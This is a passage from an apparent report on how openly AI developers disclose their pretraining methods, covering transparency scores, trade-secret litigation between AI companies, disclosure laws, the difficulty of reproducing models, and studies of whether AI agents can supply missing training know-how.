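| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
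| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 40.7 | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

(One passage of the paper gives Anthropic 43 and Meta 28, but the scores here are the ones that fit its averages.)

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their data, such as its size and mix of languages, and eight got no points for this subject. Statistics on how people use the models were the next least disclosed, at 25%, followed by compute. Only IBM and Writer, a company that sells models to businesses, disclosed how much compute the final training run took. Only IBM released code that lets others train the model. No company disclosed how much its training text overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

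IBM also itemised the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model, which it put at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches, the final pretraining run and post-training. The searches therefore cost as much as the final pretraining run. These figures cover only one small model, but most developers don't publish the figures needed to make the same comparison.

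The average score in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of that fall comes from changes in the Index. Only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made several of the others stricter. Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Midjourney were also added in 2025, and they averaged 21.5. The nine companies in both editions fell from an average of about 55 to about 49, a drop of about 6 points rather than 17, and the stricter questions could account for some of that.

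The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously shared. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Such a reversal is better evidence of growing secrecy than the average.

The December 2025 edition is still the latest. Wan and colleagues (2026) have since published the same study in a journal.

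### Competition or safety?

For the models in the Index, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta released the weights, which anyone can run or modify, but withheld most of what they knew about the data. OpenAI did the same in August 2025 with its open-weight gpt-oss models, describing the amount of training text only as "trillions of tokens". If safety were the main reason for secrecy, one would expect developers to guard the weights more closely, since these are probably more dangerous in the wrong hands than information about the data.

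Other omissions don't fit the safety explanation either. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed nothing about the environmental impact of training. Disclosing water use poses no obvious danger, though a rival could use electricity figures to estimate compute. Eight companies described how they protect their weights from theft, even though secrecy would make some sense there. Wan and colleagues point out that the eight include Anthropic and Google, which cite security as a reason for not answering other questions.

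A better safety argument is that publishing a more efficient training method helps everyone build powerful models sooner, including careless developers. Anthropic gave this reason in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), though it does publish a lot of safety research. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety concerns would reduce its publishing. But a company acting on this argument would withhold the same methods as one protecting its profits, so outsiders can't tell the two motives apart from what it publishes. When GPT-4 came out, Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that safety was not yet as pressing a reason for secrecy as competition.

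Competition explains more of the withholding. The developers of the models that probably used the most compute also disclose the least about that compute. But IBM and DeepSeek have competitors too, so what each company sells also matters. OpenAI sells access to its models, and a rival with the recipe could sell something similar. IBM sells to businesses that want assurances about what is in the training text. DeepSeek presumably gains users and recruits when other developers adopt its designs. Wan and colleagues conclude that a company's own priorities matter more than industry-wide pressures, since every large subject in the first group of questions had at least one company near the top and another at zero.

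Nobody reports how many test questions were in the training text, possibly because the figure would make the developer's benchmark scores look worse. Competition and safety don't explain the omission, since the figure wouldn't help a rival train a model or make anyone more dangerous. Copyright claims are a further reason to say little about the training text as a whole.

### Publication review and internal secrecy

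A researcher at a large laboratory usually needs permission to publish. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review, with a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and a requirement for approval from several people. Current and former staff also said the company had held back a paper because it made Gemini look worse than its rivals. Such restrictions may also discourage researchers from writing papers on topics they know are sensitive.

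Companies also restrict what their own employees can see. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI staff working on its o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office. This limits what any one person can take to a new job, but it can also make problems harder to fix. The Hugging Face engineers fixed SmolLM3's noisy loss quickly because somebody remembered a similar bug from an older project. In a laboratory with strict internal secrecy, that person might never have heard about the problem. Some writers want to go further, with state-level security around training methods.

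### Trade secrets and non-competes

The main American trade secrets law, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, provided the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor breaks the law by acquiring, disclosing or using the secret through improper means, such as theft or inducing someone to breach a duty of confidence. It is legal to work out the same method independently or to take a product apart to see how it works. A company that publishes a method can no longer claim it as a secret. To get a patent, by contrast, an inventor has to describe the invention publicly.

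Keeping a training method secret has advantages over patenting it. Every competitor could learn from a patent what to try, and the owner would then have to prove that one of them had used the method inside its own data centre.

A non-compete clause avoids that problem by stopping the employee from joining a rival. California has refused to enforce most of these clauses since 1872. The state makes a few exceptions, such as for the sale of a business, but otherwise puts people's freedom to practise their profession above the employer's interest. Tishler (2026), in *XAI V. OpenAI*, explains that in many other places an employer can argue "inevitable disclosure", meaning that someone in a similar new job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. California's courts rejected this argument in 2002, on the grounds that it would turn an ordinary employment contract into a non-compete.

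Location therefore affects how fast know-how spreads. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was using non-competes of up to a year for some staff in Britain and paying them while they waited. Much of what someone knows about training can go out of date in a year.

### xAI v. OpenAI

The first big test of these rules among AI companies began when eight people left Elon Musk's company xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI alleged that one of them, the engineer Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code to his own device. It sued Li in August and OpenAI in September, alleging that OpenAI had encouraged the thefts as part of a plan to get xAI's secrets. Its evidence was mostly about timing, since the employees had left close together, some had exchanged encrypted messages with the same recruiter,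 and they had downloaded files while negotiating their new jobs.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI on 24 February 2026. When deciding whether to dismiss a suit, a court assumes that the factual allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. Lin found that xAI had described what its employees did before they left, but nothing that OpenAI did. It hadn't alleged that OpenAI received the files, used them or made a job depend on them. Tishler points out that xAI had weakened its case by winning a temporary order that kept Li out of OpenAI, which then withdrew his offer. Since he never worked there, xAI couldn't argue that OpenAI had used his files.

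xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence, which Lin refused, and filed a new version in March. This one centred on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. xAI claimed that OpenAI was after secrets about its Grok 4 model, as ARY News' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case again, this time without permission to amend it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) quotes her concern that employers could otherwise face liability "any time they inquire about a candidate’s past work".

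The dispute isn't over. xAI gave notice of an appeal in July, and OpenAI asked for more than $1 million in legal costs the same day (Blumberg, *OpenAI's feud with Musk's xAI carries on*). Lin turned down that request on 30 September because xAI's claims, though inadequate, were not "objectively specious" (Konnath, 2026, *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*). The suit against Li himself and an FBI investigation were still under way in June (heise online, *AI secrets*).

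The court never decided whether Li or Fraiture took anything, or whether OpenAI benefited. The ruling makes it safer for a California company to hire a rival's engineers and ask them about their work, as long as it doesn't ask for confidential material. Someone who copies files still takes a serious personal risk.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July, is about devices rather than training, but it may test the same line with more specific allegations. Apple claims that OpenAI's hardware chief told Apple employees to bring designs and prototypes to their interviews (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*). In October OpenAI alleged in return that a former employee had given Apple confidential files about an unreleased AI product (Berg, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

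### Why use of a stolen method is hard to prove

If xAI's case had gone further, it would have had to show that OpenAI used the stolen material. An analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site, describes how plaintiffs have done this in other industries. The software company Autodesk pointed to oddities and bugs that a competitor's product shared with its own. WeRide, which makes self-driving cars, sued a company founded by its former chief executive. An expert testified that nobody could have independently developed what the new company demonstrated ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide.

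Neither approach works well for pretraining. A finished model's parameters don't record the learning rate, the order of the text or the designs that the team rejected. If a stolen method lets a company reach the same loss with 30% less compute, the result looks the same from outside as the effect of better data or a bigger budget. Fast development isn't suspicious either when the defendant already has hundreds of experienced engineers and releases a new model every few months. Even matching settings, such as the common 2,000-step warm-up, prove little, because developers legally copy so much from each other.

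Mondaq also emphasises that developers don't understand how their own models work. That seems less important, because the company's code and logs would show which optimiser trained a network even if nobody knew how the network produced its answers. An arbitrary constant copied from a rival's program would be excellent evidence, much like Autodesk's bugs. But those records are on the defendant's servers, and the plaintiff can usually demand them only after surviving a motion to dismiss, the stage at which xAI lost.

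If a departing employee copied nothing and just remembers the method, there may be no file to look for. Trade-secret law therefore deters people from taking code much more effectively than from using what they have learned.

### Laws that require disclosure

Lawmakers have started to push for disclosure, mostly of training data. The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for this summary covers the large public datasets, the most heavily used websites, and the kinds of licensed, user-generated and machine-written data. Most developers have to list the top 10% of domains by the amount of text collected. Regulators could first impose penalties on 2 August 2026, which was too late to affect the 2025 Index.

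Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to post a high-level summary of their datasets. The summary must include the datasets' sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, whether the data contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer cleaned them. xAI is challenging the law as a violation of its freedom of speech. The case is before a federal appeals court, where the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University has filed a brief defending the law (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

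These summaries would help a copyright owner or a curious user more than a team trying to reproduce a model. Developers using the EU template, for instance, report the amount of text only in broad bands. One band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, which includes both GPT-3 and Chinchilla, and the next covers everything larger, including both SmolLM3 and MAI-Thinking-1. A competitor could learn where to crawl from a list of domains, which has some value, but not which pages to keep, and a developer like Microsoft AI discards most of the pages it crawls.

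California's question about data cleaning comes closer to know-how, but a developer can answer it in a sentence. "We removed duplicates" would accurately describe both the version of FineWeb that failed and the one that worked. Neither law requires developers to publish their learning rates, training code or failed runs.

The EU requires developers of the most capable models to document more than they must publish, including the architecture, training method and compute, and to give this documentation to its AI Office on request. The office must keep trade secrets confidential, so it may learn how a company trained its model without competitors finding out.

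## Judging whether a published model can be reproduced

Whether someone else could train a model again from the documents its developer gives the AI Office depends partly on what counts as the same model. People use "reproduce" for three quite different results.

The strictest is an exact copy, with every parameter identical to the last bit. A statistical match is a new run of the same recipe whose loss and test scores differ from the original's by no more than chance would explain. An equal is a model that someone builds by any method and that does about as well as the original on the tests they care about. Each takes a different set of materials:

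| Material | Exact copy | Statistical match | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | To confirm the match | To run both models through the same tests | Helpful, but access to the model is enough |
| Training code | The exact version | Code that does the same thing | Helpful |
| Training text | Every token | The same text, or the same sources and filters | Text of similar quality |
| Data order | Essential | Unnecessary if the shuffle is good | Unnecessary |
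| Random seeds | Essential | Unnecessary, but results from several seeds are very useful | Unnecessary |
| Hyperparameters | Every value and every mid-run change | Every value and every mid-run change | A good starting point |
| Logs | To find the step where two runs part | To check the loss along the way | To learn what went wrong |
| Software versions and hardware | Essential | Occasionally important | Unnecessary |

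An exact copy is most useful as proof that the developer disclosed everything used in training. If an outsider trains on the released text with the released code and gets identical parameters, the developer can't have left anything out, such as a dataset it had no licence for. A statistical match is weaker proof, since a small undisclosed dataset might hardly change the scores, but it does show that the published recipe works. A model that only matches the original's performance is still what a competitor wants, but it may show nothing about the recipe, because its builders may not have used the recipe.

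Released weights make a reproduction easier to check because the original and new models can be run on the same test. This matters because scores depend on the details of the test. Marin's 32-billion-parameter model did much better on school mathematics when the team laid out the same questions differently, so a gap between a new model's score and a published one may come only from the layout.

Training logs with intermediate scores let a team catch problems early. The SmolLM3 team noticed its bug after a trillion tokens because it had SmolLM2's scores from the same point in training. With only a final score for comparison, it would have noticed the bug ten trillion tokens later.

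### Rounding and exact copies

It is difficult to reproduce a model exactly because computers round their results, so the order of additions matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds from left to right, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. A training step adds up gradients from many chips, and the order depends on the number of chips, how the program divides the network among them and the version of the mathematics library. Each step starts from the result of the one before, so a difference in the last digit can grow.

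Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, trained 72 small models on a shared cluster with several types of GPU. When they repeated a run with the same seed on a different machine, they didn't get the same model. The loss partway through training differed by 0.01 to 0.02. The final loss had a standard deviation of only 0.006 across runs with different seeds, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the loss is noisier mid-run.

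An exact copy is possible on a single machine, and Meta relies on this when it repeats a deterministic run to find faulty chips. To copy a large model exactly, an outsider would need the same number and type of chips in the same arrangement. Few outsiders could get that hardware, even if the developer published every detail.

A lab can also release its training text without releasing the order in which the text was used. The program behind Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, shuffles documents before joining them into sequences of 2,049 tokens, so a different seed changes the sequences themselves, as well as their order. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released the shuffled and tokenised text for each of their seeds so that others don't have to reconstruct it.

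Software versions can matter even for a statistical match. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of the first 21 records in the modded-nanogpt speed contest came entirely from upgrading PyTorch, the library that the training program runs on. Someone who reran the new script with the old version of PyTorch would have failed to reproduce the record and found nothing wrong with the script.

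### How much depends on the seed

To recognise a statistical match, a team has to know how much two runs of the same recipe normally differ. *PolyPythias*, the most thorough public attempt to measure this, retrained five Pythia models (14 to 410 million parameters) nine times each with the original code, settings and text, changing only the seeds. Each run covered about 300 billion tokens. By the formula C = 6ND, the 45 new runs took about 1.1 × 10²² operations, roughly a twentieth of SmolLM3's pretraining.

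For models of the same size, average scores were very similar whatever the seed. Individual answers were much less so. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − c)/(1 − c)

Here p is the share of questions on which two models give the same answer, and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. From about step 10,000, κ stayed at about 0.5. If each question has four options and the models choose each equally often, c is 0.25, so p is about 0.63. Two models could therefore have the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the questions. These were small models that got many questions wrong, and larger ones would probably agree more often.

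Two of the 50 runs went badly. Both were at the largest size, and both had loss spikes and ended with unusually low scores. Someone who trained the 410-million-parameter model once, without making any mistake, might therefore have had a one-in-five chance of a bad result and might have blamed a detail missing from the paper. (Ten runs are too few to pin the risk down. Anything from about 3% to 55% would fit.)

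van der Wal and colleagues found that statistics of the parameters, such as their average size, drifted away from normal in the two bad runs long before the scores fell. But they needed data from at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps to predict a run's final score reliably, by which time a team would have spent 84% of the computing.

To separate the sources of variation, Kim and colleagues trained 300-million-parameter models on 200 million tokens, five for each of three conditions. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0082 when they changed both the starting parameters and the data order, 0.0076 when they changed only the starting parameters, and 0.0072 when they changed only the order. With five runs each, the differences between these figures are not meaningful. But either source alone evidently causes most of the variation, so publishing one seed without the other would hardly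 help.

The variation in final loss between runs gives a rough test of whether a reproduction matches the original. If the final loss of single runs has a standard deviation of s, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of √2·s. When s is 0.006, 95% of pairs should differ by less than about 0.017. A team whose loss is 0.01 above the original's is within this range, but a team whose loss is 0.05 above it should look for a missing detail.

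Judging a reproduction by its benchmark scores also requires allowing for variation between random seeds. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) studies models that train on artificial sequences, such as nested brackets, before they see ordinary text. Three models with 3 billion parameters, trained without the artificial sequences and differing only in their seeds, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 on a set of tests. Bracket training added 1.7 to 1.9 points each time, so a repeat would also find a gain. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a team that repeated the experiment once could have found that the technique harms grammar or that it helps.

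Almost nobody measures this variation for large models. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten 7-billion-parameter models that Madaan and colleagues trained with different seeds in 2024, but those checkpoints aren't public. *Signal and Noise* (2025) proposes a substitute that takes less compute, measuring how much the score moves between the last few checkpoints of one run. That gives some idea of how noisy a benchmark is, but it can't show how often the same recipe would have produced a run that diverged.

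### Marin 32B, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3

The three models below differ far more in what a reader could do with them than in how good they are:

| Material | Marin 32B | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only in post-trained form for the two largest |
| Training code | Yes | Some components | No |
| Training text | Public collections | No | No |
| Data order and seeds | In the code | No | No |
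| Hyperparameters | Yes, with mid-run changes | Most | Architecture only |
| Logs | Yes | No | No |
| Best realistic result | A statistical match | An equal | An equal |

A team could build DeepSeek-V3's network and follow its learning-rate schedule. But a loss depends on the text the model has to predict, so without DeepSeek's text the team would have nothing to compare its loss with during the run. It could test both models on the same held-out text only at the end. If its model did worse, the cause might be the data, a bug or bad luck, and DeepSeek's report wouldn't help much in finding out which. To reproduce Qwen3, the team would also have to find its own learning rate and batch size.

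Marin 32B is about as open as a model can be, but it would still be hard to reproduce. It can't be copied exactly because the training run moved between groups of chips, and a faithful reproduction would also have to repeat the run's accidents, such as the 6,000 steps without a limit on updates.

Marin's code doesn't always produce the files that Marin trained on. Marin's first cooldown used an old file of leaked test questions that its current code would have dropped. An outsider who ran the published code at that point would have trained on different text and, if the leak really caused Marin's lower score on school mathematics, would have scored better. Marin discarded that cooldown, but the same thing could happen with any dataset that a team prepares once and reuses for months. To rule it out, a developer would have to publish a fingerprint of the exact data used in training.

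A statistical match seems possible in principle. It would take about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 870,000 hours on a well-run H100, which would cost $2.6 million at $3 an hour. The team would also have to spend the first 80,000 steps training a design that Marin's developers know to be unstable, and hope for similar spikes. A sensible team would instead use QK-norm from the first step and get a slightly different, probably better model. So when a model has a complicated history, even complete records mostly help people build an equally good model rather than reproduce the original.

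### GPT-2, from $43,000 to $73

People have reproduced GPT-2 more often than any other large language model. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 and at first withheld the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, because it was worried about misuse. The paper gave the architecture and explained that the training text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. It didn't include the text itself, the training code, the learning rates or the length of the run.

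Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, trained a model of the same size that summer, following the published specification as closely as he could. He warned in the notes to his code that the model didn't reach the original's full performance and that he hadn't found a bug that would explain why. With one run and no logs to compare it with, he couldn't tell whether the problem was a missing detail, a mistake or bad luck.

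Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, had more success. They used Reddit links to rebuild the collection of web pages, adapted the code for another model, Grover, and reported results similar to GPT-2's on most test sets. OpenAI released its own weights that November.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since repeated the exercise with newer methods:

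| Run | Computing cost | What it matched |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's original, 2019 | About $43,000, by Karpathy's estimate | – |
| Gokaslan and Cohen, 2019 | About $50,000 | Loss on most test sets |
| Karpathy's llm.c, 2024 | $672 | Score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense |
| Karpathy's nanochat, January 2026 | About $73 | Average score on 22 tests |

The nanochat run took about three hours on eight H100s. The cost fell by a factor of nearly 600 because of faster chips, better-filtered text and many small improvements, several of them from the modded-nanogpt contest. All of these are publicly available, so anyone can repeat the run.

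None of these models is a statistical match for GPT-2, because OpenAI never released its training text. The later ones weren't meant to be. They use a different design, different text, or both, and count as GPT-2's equals on the chosen test, but might not on another. Karpathy trained on educational web pages, and Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on such pages was worse at predicting Reddit posts. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on pages that Reddit users liked, so it might well still do better on text of that kind.

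GPT-2 is also an easy case because, by the time Karpathy reproduced it, researchers had spent five years working out what the paper left out, and he could compare every result with OpenAI's weights.

### OLMo 2 and a more expensive equal

Marin 32B is something like a reproduction of OLMo 2 32B, with the same dimensions but a different mixture of text. It scored slightly higher on average, much higher on programming, and lower on school mathematics.

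Marin reached this result with about 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations, including the discarded cooldown. At the same $3 an hour, the H100 time would cost about $3 million. The Allen Institute's openness saved Marin a good deal of work, but only where Marin followed the published recipe. Readers can't tell from a complete recipe which parts are safe to change. Marin left out OLMo 2's QK-norm, for example, and had to add it later.

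### Can AI systems supply the missing details?

Most of what Marin, Leahy and the SmolLM3 team lacked was ordinary know-how that someone already had. Language models are trained on nearly all the public papers and code, so they might be able to supply it.

Li and colleagues built PaperRepro to reproduce machine-learning papers in general. It works in four stages. First, several copies of a language model rank the papers that the target paper cites, keeping those with public code that looks relevant. The system then compares the target with each of these papers to identify which parts it can reuse, which it must adapt and which it must write from scratch. Next, it repeatedly runs the resulting program, compares the results with the reported ones and makes repairs. Finally, it consults a list of common practices compiled earlier by reproducing other papers from the same field.

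The test covered 40 papers that appeared after the start of 2025. The team measured the gap between PaperRepro's program and the official code as the difference between their scores divided by the higher score. This gap averaged 10.04%, against 34.7% for the best earlier system. It ranged from about 3% in long-term forecasting to 25% in anomaly detection.

An average gap of 10% is hard to interpret, because a program that doesn't run counts as a gap of 100%. Nine perfect reproductions and one program that crashes would average 10%, and so would ten programs that are each off by 10%. The repair stage also uses the paper's reported results as a target, so it can keep changing the program until the scores match, which doesn't guarantee that the program does what the paper describes. However, experts who read the code rated its faithfulness at about 8.5 out of 10.

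PaperRepro takes its three kinds of tacit knowledge from Collins, though he would presumably call its list of common practices explicit, since it is written down. Switching off only the stage that runs and repairs the program raised the gap from about 10% to about 50%, while removing the list of common practices alone raised it to between 37% and 39%. The system therefore made up for what the papers left out largely by trial and error. This was possible because the papers were about recommendation systems, time series and graphs, and their models take little enough compute to train many times. A team that needs three weeks for each attempt can't work this way.

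*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* is closer to pretraining. It has 19 tasks, each based on two successive records from the modded-nanogpt contest. An AI agent gets the older record's script and has to make it as fast as the newer one, with or without a hint. The hints are pseudocode, a description in words or a short imitation of a paper. The score is the share of the speed-up that the agent recovers:

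share recovered = (old time − agent's time) / (old time − new time)

If the record fell from ten minutes to eight and the agent reaches nine, it has recovered half of the improvement. The agents used models from early 2025, such as OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, and they fell well short even with detailed hints. They had a description of the change and a working script to start from, so the difficulty was in implementing the change rather than in any unpublished information.

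That result is out of date. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 project by Prime Intellect in which agents beat the human baseline on the same contest. Each attempt takes a few minutes and ends with a single number, so agents can try a great many variations.

### Forecasting a run from its first fifth

An experienced engineer can often look at the start of a loss curve and guess how it will end. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* tests whether language models can do the same. Its benchmark, Tea Leaves, has 682 real training runs. 150 are pretraining runs, and the rest are fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and assorted runs from the Hugging Face Hub. Given the first 20% of a curve, the settings, a description and some of the code, the model predicts the curve at eight later points.

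The authors score each forecast against the laziest possible one, which is that the curve stays where it is:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast / error of repeating the last value)

On pretraining and fine-tuning runs together, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a skill of 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program had 0.62, so the language model's errors were about a tenth smaller. On pretraining runs alone, the two tied at 0.66, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 0.70. Memory of published runs doesn't seem to explain the language models' scores, because both models did at least as well on 129 runs that began after the researchers had fixed the test.

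Smooth loss curves turned out to be a poor test of know-how, because most of the answer can be inferred from the shape of the first fifth. Adding the description and the code didn't consistently help. Two of the other experiments are better tests. In one, a model saw two finished curves and two sets of settings and had to match them. The strongest models were right 82% to 86% of the time, but three of the nine did no better than chance.

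The other experiment used the 72 small models the team had trained itself. In half of them, the program stopped updating the embeddings at step 150 of 500. The language models saw only the first 100 steps, so the curves they saw ended before the change. When given a description of the change, both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 picked the run with the lower final loss in all 36 pairs. Always assuming that a change makes things worse would have worked equally well, so Zhao and colleagues trained another 72 models in which some changes helped and others hurt. GPT-5.6 Sol was right on all 36 of the new pairs and Claude Opus 5 on 35.

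That shows real, though fairly basic, understanding of training. Freezing part of a network early raised the loss by 0.116, about 19 times the standard deviation between seeds, and most engineers would have expected it to raise the loss. Pretraining teams mostly argue about changes with far smaller effects, and the experiment didn't test any of those.

The models were much worse at predicting failure. The team collected 100 runs that eventually failed and 200 similar ones that didn't. When a run was going to fail within the next 2% of its planned length, the best language models ranked it as riskier than a healthy run about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They did worse when the failure was further away. If the team allowed one false alarm for every five healthy runs, no general method caught even half the failures. The logs may be the problem, because each contains only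 a single curve. Marin's engineers got their best clue from the size of the optimiser's updates, which a loss curve doesn't show.

Records of similar runs helped most. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given the complete curves of three related runs, its error fell by 39%. Giving the models tools and literature search made little difference. A curve-fitting program given the same three runs did about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol, so the benefit came from the records rather than the language model.

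### Judgement in open-ended research

An experienced researcher does more than predict curves. Kirgis and colleagues tested the rest of the work by giving the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model and separate credit for GPUs. The papers' original authors then reviewed what it wrote.

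The agent did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. It started with ideas much like the authors' own but tested them on small or artificial datasets and treated the weak results as findings. It gave up its most ambitious goals within ten hours and spent less than half of its $3,000 budget. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, it added caveats instead of redoing the experiment. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, went wrong in nearly all the same ways.

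The reviewers may have been harsh, because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI system had written the papers. The test also covered only two papers, neither about pretraining, and the team plans to repeat it with newer models. But the agent could do each experiment and didn't know when to distrust the result, which resembles the impatience that the Glasgow physicists had to unlearn.

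### From small runs to frontier ones

All of these tests use runs that take little compute compared with frontier pretraining. One run in the Tea Leaves sweep took 500 steps and about 5 × 10¹⁶ operations. Marin 32B took roughly 26 million times as many operations, and it is well below the frontier. The benchmark's ordinary dense models have at most 412 million parameters, and two thirds of its pretraining runs come from Marin, which keeps unusually good logs.

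Some of agents' abilities should still carry over to large runs. Preparing one involves writing a lot of code, adapting known techniques and running many ablations, and agents can already do much of that. For SmolLM3, ablations took 27% of the computing time. An agent that proposed and ran them well could save a team months of work, and the Prime Intellect result suggests that agents are good at this kind of search.

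No benchmark here includes a fault that appears only in very long runs, such as Marin's spikes or SmolLM3's slow data loader. PaperRepro relied mostly on trial and error, which isn't practical when one attempt takes months. The finding that nobody can reliably predict whether a run will fail comes from small models, where a failed run wastes little compute.

There is little public evidence from inside the companies. OpenAI has advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol helped to post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this. The claim is also about post-training, where runs are shorter. A frontier laboratory has thousands of detailed logs from its own earlier runs, including failed ones. If the 39% improvement in Tea Leaves is any guide, the same language model would be considerably more useful to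 that laboratory than to a team training its first model.

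## Estimating how much missing know-how slows a follower

A laboratory with thousands of old training logs has an advantage over a newcomer, but the size of that advantage is hard to measure. Some researchers compare compute efficiency, meaning how much training compute different developers need to reach the same score. Others measure how long a follower takes to match the leader.

Efficiency comparisons cover only finished, released models, so they leave out a team that gives up after three diverging runs. A lag also includes delays unrelated to know-how, such as waiting for chips, and a rich follower can make up for inexperience by buying more chips. Both methods rely on benchmark scores, which a developer can raise by training on similar questions.

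### The "secret sauce" regression

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared the efficiency of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They collected each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, calculated its training compute as 6ND, and fitted this equation:

ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

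Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and c is the compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which rises more steadily with compute than the score itself. The term δ represents progress shared across the field and is the same for all models from the same period. The term ν represents the "secret sauce" and is the same for all models from one developer. The term ε is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

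The slope β came out at 0.79, so ten times the compute would raise a score of 30% to about 49%. Dividing any other effect by the slope converts it into an equivalent amount of compute:

M = 10^(effect/β)

Shared progress between the first period and the last added 0.692 to the log-odds, as much as multiplying compute by 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. By the same calculation, Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, while DeepSeek used it only 2.3 times as efficiently.

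Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores. Mertens and colleagues put the developers' share at 14% to 18%, while nearly half of the variation was specific to individual models. The picture changes at the frontier, which they study by comparing the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5:

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
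|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (score rises from 30.2% to 84.6%) | +2.5 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding. Compute accounts for 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's, which is the source of the paper's headline figure of 80% to 90%. Mertens and colleagues conclude that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to compute. They think secret sauce matters more for making small models cheaply.

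They also found that, after allowing for developer and period, models at the 90th percentile were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. That is about the difference between scoring 60% and 30% with the same compute.

### How well the 80 to 90% holds up

OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, from estimates on the website LifeArchitect.ai, and they say such estimates are very uncertain. If the true figure were ten times lower, compute would contribute about 2.1 to the improvement instead of 2.9, which is still most of the gain, and GPT-4.5 would look much less inefficient for its size.

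The study's check without these estimates has a more serious problem. It treats DeepSeek-V3 as the best model of the last period and puts its training compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which comes from using all 671 billion parameters in 6ND. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, puts its compute at 3.3 × 10²⁴, about 18 times less. By that figure, DeepSeek-V3 used four times as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which at a slope of 0.79 accounts for only about a quarter of its improvement. This estimate is rough, because correcting the other mixture-of-experts models would also change the slope. But it suggests that most of this particular gain came from better methods and data, and that DeepSeek is much more efficient than the study's 2.3 implies.

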